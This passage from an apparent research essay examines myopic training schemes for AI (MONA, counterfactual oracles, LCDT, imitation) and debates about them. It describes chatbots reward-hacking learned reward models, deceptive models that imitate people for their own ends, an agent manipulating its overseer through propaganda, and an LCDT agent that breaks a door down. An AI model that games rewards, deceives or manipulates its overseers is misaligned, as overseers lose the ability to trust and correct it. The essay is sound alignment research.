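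Short-horizon training is already common. *MONA three month later* describes the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, one response at a time, as roughly MONA without the immediate reward from the environment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) shows that much reward hacking remains under this kind of training. Its chatbots trained first on single replies scored by a learned reward model, then on whole conversations with simulated users. They learned many of the same tricks in both settings, such as stacking several questions in one reply or phrasing questions as a choice of options. Neither horizon prevented these tricks, because each one raises the reward within a single reply.

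### How models reason about copies and predictors

Xu and Hubinger's button example depends on an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copies' choices. Researchers have measured this tendency mostly by asking models about puzzles such as Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because their contents are already fixed, while an evidential decision theorist takes only the closed one.

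Every model tested for *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* took only the closed box. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* repeated the question with the models of early 2026 and added two more puzzles. It reports that the models take one box, smoke in the smoking puzzle, and give the "thirder" answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the smoking puzzle, smoking is harmless, but a hidden condition causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. A causal reasoner would smoke, while a simple evidential reasoner would abstain. Taking one box and also smoking fits neither theory, but it does fit functional decision theory (FDT), whose followers choose as if they were setting the output of every copy of their own reasoning.

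In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a sleeping woman is woken once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember earlier awakenings. Asked for the probability of heads, "thirders" answer one third because they count each awakening separately. This kind of reasoning would let the hostile simulator, with its 1,000 copies, sway the charity's forecast.

Training data may have strongly influenced these answers. A commenter noticed that some of them used the name "Omega" for the predictor, as people do on the forum LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular. The reasoning may also be shallow, because in pilot tests for *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, models cooperated with an exact twin less often than they took one box, although the two problems have the same structure.

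DTBench, a set of 537 questions that Epoch AI reports on and that Oesterheld mostly wrote, separates what a model knows about decision theories from whether it agrees with them. It has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about the model's own attitudes. According to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, Oesterheld and others found in 2024 that more capable models were more likely to take one box. In a University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, models scored 93.8% on questions about evidential decision theory but only 48.7% on questions about causal decision theory. If other models are similar, a developer can't count on getting a causal reasoner just by prompting for one.

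Training can shift these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes reinforcement learning on games between Kimi K2.6 and its twin. After training, over 1,000 samples, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct, and the change extended to abstract questions unrelated to the games. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

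A developer might therefore be able to train a model to stop treating its copies' choices as its own. That would help in the button example but not with the charity's donors, because a causal reasoner would still report 1.0 there.

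## What the restrictions cost in capability

A counterfactual oracle learns only from erased episodes, in which nobody sees its answer. At an erasure rate of 1%, it needs about a million questions to collect 10,000 labelled cases. Raising the rate speeds this up, but collecting 10,000 cases still means that people never see 10,000 answers they wanted.

The charity makes one appeal a week, so a 1% erasure rate gives one erased appeal about every two years. To estimate a chance near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, the oracle needs 100 results from erased appeals, which would take about 190 years. Rubi and Johannes describe this kind of training as expensive and slow, and say it passes up chances to learn useful information.

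Training on old records first avoids much of this loss in capability, since the erased episodes are then needed only to correct for what has changed. But if the oracle answers 1,000 questions a month and donors' habits shift for a month, it has only about ten erased episodes from which to detect the shift.

The published episodes can also make learning harder. Armstrong and O'Rourke give them a reward of zero, so a learner that averages the rewards for each possible report gets averages of −0.0025 for a report of 0.5 and −0.005 for a report of 1.0, instead of −0.25 and −0.50. The learner does better if it skips those episodes.

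Automatic scoring limits what people can ask an oracle. A program can check whether a fundraising appeal reached its target, but not whether the letter is good. In Dai's version, a person writes her own letter before anyone sees the oracle's, and a program measures how far apart they are. But two good letters may share few sentences, and the oracle scores best by predicting what she would write, so it isn't rewarded for writing a better letter than hers.

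The answers also describe a world where nobody read them. For tomorrow's weather this makes no difference. But suppose the charity should hire a hall only if its chance of success is above 0.53. The oracle reports 0.5, so the charity publishes that figure and doesn't hire the hall, even though publishing it has raised the chance to 0.55. The charity could ask what will happen once it publishes 0.5, but that answer would never be scored in an erased episode. Except with warnings, the error does the most harm where the answer matters most, because people mostly want forecasts so they can act on them.

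### When a person decides the reward

Under LCDT, no one has to go without an answer, but the agent has no incentive to do its task whenever its reward depends on a human judgment. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* shows this with two versions of an approval problem.

Suppose an assistant can write a polite letter or a rude one for a charity's director, who reads it and gives a reward of 1 if it is polite and 0 if it is rude. A CDT agent writes the polite letter. An LCDT agent cuts the causal link from its letter to her judgment, and predicts that judgment from its prior over which letter it will write. If the prior gives each letter a probability of 0.5, the agent expects a reward of 0.5 whichever it writes, so a penalty of 0.01 for the effort of being polite is enough to make it write the rude letter.

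In the other version, the director says beforehand which letter she wants, and a program compares the assistant's letter with her choice. The letter no longer affects the reward through her decision, so LCDT cuts no causal links. The agent expects a reward of 1 for the polite letter and 0 for the rude one, so it writes the polite one.

The same letter earns the reward in both versions, and the agent knows the same facts. Designers can therefore recover the lost ability by collecting the human judgment first. This works only if people can say in advance what they want, but a director may recognize an excellent letter that she could not have described beforehand.

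In the discussion of the post, Holtman extended the point to reinforcement learning. If a person in the agent's surroundings supplies the reward, a lonely agent rates a random policy as highly as any other, so it ignores the reward. If a sensor or ordinary software supplies the reward, the agent may perform very well, and it loses its incentive to manipulate bystanders. Chatbot training often falls between these cases, because a learned reward model stands in for the human raters. A lonely agent would try to score well only if its diagram didn't label the reward model as an agent.

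Shimi and Hubinger admit that their agent can't even ask someone to open a door. Suppose getting through adds 1 to the agent's utility, and a person opens the door with probability 0.9 if asked and 0.1 otherwise. Asking subtracts 0.01, while breaking the door down subtracts 0.3 and always works. The agent assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to asking, so it expects the person to open the door half of the time whatever it does.

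| Action | True expected value | Value that LCDT calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Wait | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Break the door down | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Instead of doing nothing, an agent that sees no use in asking for help may choose a cruder method that needs nobody's cooperation, such as breaking the door down.

### Results that arrive too late

A predictor that maximizes only its score over the next month has no incentive to be accurate on a question that resolves in three months, because every report earns the same score within that month. Discounting later rewards instead of ignoring them reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each month's delay halves the value of a reward, a result three months away counts for one eighth. Research that lowers the expected loss by 0.05 is then worth only 0.00625 to the predictor, which won't do it if the effort carries a penalty of 0.01.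 Recursive forecasting tries to avoid this problem by using a chain of short forecasts.

Myopic agents have a related problem, because someone else has to look ahead for them. Ordinary training for a Go program only requires recognizing a won game, and the program works out which moves led to the win. A myopic program needs a judge who can evaluate each move when the program makes it. One critic of myopic training argued in 2020 that this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, by years or decades. The same problem arises in everyday tasks such as writing email, where the overseer of a strictly myopic agent has to rate each message when the agent sends it, rather than waiting for the reply as an ordinary overseer could.

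Defenders of myopic training answered that when a plan runs for decades, somebody has to predict its results anyway. They also expected mistakes in approval to be less dangerous than mistakes in a reward. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points by going round in circles. A person rating its individual moves would have disapproved. The overseer also needn't be weaker than the agent, because amplification lets her consult copies of it.

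That is a reasonable defence of the training method, but it doesn't show that the resulting agent would think only about the present. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the overseer's approval of action *a* in situation *s*. For any such *M*, a far-sighted agent with the reward

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *M*(*s*′, *a*′)

has the same best policy as the myopic one. Here *s*′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there. Suppose γ is 1, the overseer's approval of a first move is 5, and her approval of the best last move after it is 4. The far-sighted agent then gets 1 for the first move and 4 for the last, a total of 5. If the overseer rates actions by their long-term value, both agents have to estimate that value, and both may do so by planning.

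The critic also doubted that a myopic agent would be less likely to manipulate its overseer. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished book would contain propaganda for AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to foresee the rest of the book. If she foresees it in enough detail to judge whether it will sell, the propaganda may work on her too, and she may reward the paragraph that leads to it. If she can't foresee it in that much detail, she can't train the agent to write good novels.

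Hubinger replied that imitation avoids this dilemma. The overseer writes her own answer and a program measures how close the agent's answer is to hers, so she never judges the agent's work.

### Competence by imitation

The same reply is the main defence of LCDT. A lonely agent that can't ask for a door to be opened might still predict what a capable planner would do, and people could then carry out the plan. Hubinger, posting as evhub (2021), in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, built a full strategy on such agents. ("Prosaic" alignment means aligning systems built with current machine-learning methods.) It has eight steps:

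1. Find a simple class of agents that could do everything people want from advanced AI but would never deceive anyone. His best guess was agents that care only about their next action.
2. Develop tools that can tell whether a model belongs to this class, provided it isn't already deceptive.
3. Develop a training procedure that never takes a model out of the class.
4. Use the tools to get a model into the class early in training, before it is capable of deception.
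5. Continue training from there on any task, relying on step 3 to keep the model in the class.
6. Test the model widely and retrain it wherever it fails. Since it isn't pretending, good behavior in tests is real evidence about similar situations.
7. Get the leading AI company to build its best systems this way, and expect the others to copy it.
8. Use those systems to design the next ones, and to end the period in which a smaller company could still build something misaligned.

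Hubinger expected the second step to be the hardest and the seventh to be the next hardest. The third step also has to be nearly perfect. If each update had a one-in-a-million chance of taking the model out of the class, the model would have only a 37% chance of staying in it through a million updates. He presented the plan as unlikely to succeed but worth trying, because he thought humanity was already behind.

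Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, thought that nearly all the difficulty lay in the first step. He compared discussing the other steps to mice discussing what they will do after they have belled the cat. His test case was designing a molecular machine that must work for hours or days. Any system that designs such a machine must deal with distant consequences, whether it consists of transistors or of short-sighted reasoners.

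A commenter called TekhneMakre restated this as a kind of conservation law: if a plan reliably achieves chosen effects far away, the system that made it must have reasoned about those effects. Yudkowsky endorsed the wording. Alex Turner gave an everyday example. If either of two roads to the shop may be closed and you always arrive, your plan must depend on which one is closed. A plan to change the world must allow for many more such complications, including people who try to stop it.

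### Thinking ahead without wanting anything later

Hubinger accepted the conservation law and agreed that any useful imitator would have to understand exactly how long-term planning works. But he denied that the imitator would have to choose its own outputs for their long-term effects.

Suppose a model imitates a director who is planning a three-month campaign. To predict her first letter, the model may have to work out the whole campaign, including how donors will react in the third month. Suppose it predicts that she will send letter A with probability 0.75 and letter B with probability 0.25, and that B would raise more money. A model with the goal of raising money would write B, but the imitator writes A because its goal is to match her letter. It writes A even if B would make her next letter easier to predict.

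Hubinger defines the safe class by a goal that concerns the agent's output and not the output's effects on the world, although the agent may think about the world as much as it needs to. Steven Byrnes suggested that the imitator looks far ahead in the director's world but is short-sighted about its own training and the computers it runs on. It can imitate a director who plans to win over donors without planning to win over its own developers.

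He gave LCDT as evidence that such a class exists. But three months after introducing it, he didn't expect the final solution to look much like LCDT, because LCDT requires specifying what an agent is. He hoped instead for a definition that needs only a stable boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. Collman still thought LCDT removed the incentives it was meant to remove but would be too broken to do anything useful.

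Another commenter, dxu, argued on Yudkowsky's behalf that a faithful imitation of a deceptive planner will be deceptive, and that an imitation too rough to reproduce the deception will also be too rough to reproduce the planning. Hubinger answered that developers should imitate something that doesn't deceive. They can't run the original instead because, in the case of HCH's endless tree of people, for instance, it would be far too slow.

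The defence therefore needs a trustworthy original and a good copy. Edouard Harris illustrated it with Bob, a clever man who wishes everyone well. A simulated Bob running a million times faster than the real one could do a million years of alignment work in one year. Yudkowsky replied that copies that good would come many years too late, and that imperfect ones would kill people if developers scaled them up to do vast amounts of work. Hubinger agreed this was a fair objection to plain imitation, since training a model to act like Bob would probably produce a model with some other goal that happened to make it behave like him.

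Small errors can also grow when an imitator acts for a long time. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitator's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. An error that grew by 10% at every step would be 117 times as large after fifty steps. The result concerns continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, so it doesn't apply directly to models that write text. It also has exceptions, for example when the expert's demonstrations are varied enough.

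Hubinger thought HCH was probably safe but too weak for the hardest tasks, so even a perfect imitation of it might not be enough. He proposed giving the myopic agent a more ambitious target. In imitative generalization, the agent looks for the hypothesis with the highest product of the prior probability HCH gives it and the likelihood of the data under it. Suppose HCH gives one theory of donors' behavior a prior probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, but the records are ten times as likely under the second. The products are then in the ratio 0.8 to 2, so the agent reports the second theory. The agent can therefore reach conclusions that the people in the HCH tree didn't already believe.

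### Whether a trained model would keep the distinction

An agent with a short-sighted goal can still think about the distant future without contradiction. TekhneMakre objected that training would rarely produce such an agent, because a model that can plan for distant effects already contains most of what it needs to pursue them. Even imitation takes some strategy, since the model has to organize its own thinking, and TekhneMakre found the idea of a model that tries only to imitate barely consistent.

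Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't adopt HCH's long-term goals. The model has to represent those goals anyway, so a separate goal of imitation seems like extra work. A model that has the director's goals and a model that has the goal of matching her letters will write the same letters throughout training. They may diverge later, when the first finds a better way to raise money.

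Hubinger conceded that training on imitation alone would most likely produce the wrong goal, so he planned to use inspection tools, starting before the model could deceive. His plan required only that the right kind of agent be simple enough to find and preserve with those tools. When Ngo asked why short-sighted imitation was more natural than obedience, Hubinger answered that people already knew how to build weak short-sighted optimizers but not obedient ones of any strength.

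*How complex are myopic imitators* (2022), written under Hubinger's guidance, tried to measure this simplicity. It describes a model that generates candidate answers and passes them through a series of evaluators. An evaluator is a "decision point" if the candidate it selects could become the model's final output. The model is myopic if no decision point chooses based on long-term consequences. It can still be myopic if its representation of a human includes a far-sighted evaluator, because that evaluator only helps predict what the human would say. This makes Hubinger's distinction precise, but only where candidate answers can be told apart from other information, and in a real network they may not be separate.

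The post then assumes that training picks a program at random from those that fit the data perfectly, and that each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. A program 20 bits shorter than another is therefore about a million times as likely. A straightforward imitator can be very short because a model that already understands people has some internal function for predicting their replies, and the imitator only has to call it. Functions that the model uses often also have shorter internal names, and halving how often a function is used adds one bit to its name.

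On these assumptions, myopic imitators are usually more likely than deceptive models that imitate people for their own ends. But an imitator has to memorize every training answer it would otherwise get wrong. If it starts 20 bits ahead but needs 30 bits of corrections that the deceptive model doesn't, the deceptive model becomes about a thousand times as likely as the imitator. One of the two leading imitators also only predicts what its training set would contain, which in some cases makes it behave very badly on new inputs.

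The result gives Hubinger's side a little support. Its author is confident that the assumptions don't hold for current deep learning, and offers the method as the main contribution. No experiment has settled Ngo's question either. Such an experiment would need a model that imitates a planner well, and would then have to give it a chance to pursue the planner's goal by means the planner wouldn't use.

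### Agents on long tasks

In 2026, companies train their leading models as agents and use them on long tasks. Rewarding a model for the finished result teaches it to choose early actions for their later effects, which these restrictions prevent. It can also teach the model methods that no person would have demonstrated or approved in advance. A model trained to imitate people has to get such methods from somewhere else, and the proposed sources, HCH and imitative generalization, remain mostly theoretical. MONA did well on tasks with two steps and an overseer who understood the purpose of each, but a task with hundreds of steps is much harder to oversee.

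The seventh step of Hubinger's plan looks like the weakest. Quintin Pope objected at the time that companies adopt whatever performs best, and that few would follow a leader whose safer method gave worse results. Hubinger replied that alignment is part of performance in any practical product. That is true of faults customers notice, such as ignoring instructions, but companies have much less reason to accept a restriction against deception if deception hasn't yet harmed them.

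Restricted predictors remain attractive for large numbers of short-term forecasts that a machine can score. An oracle that answers a million questions a day about deliveries or electricity demand gets 10,000 labelled cases a day from a 1% erasure rate. The restrictions also reduce capability little where the answer can't affect the outcome, as when a scientist asks what a planned measurement will show.

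People can also supply the foresight themselves. Donald Hobson, another participant in the 2021 discussion, imagined engineers using a program to search for the arrangement of 100 atoms that best transmits a turning force. The engineers then combine many such parts into a machine, following their own long-term plan. People could divide work with an oracle in the same way, though this is slower than handing the whole project to an agent.

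An oracle could also check the agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action will do damage. Operators would block the action if the estimate was high, so they would never find out whether the estimate was right. To score the oracle by erasure, they would sometimes have to let an action go ahead without reading the estimate. The risk would be acceptable for small actions that are easy to undo, but not for dangerous ones, where they most need accurate estimates.
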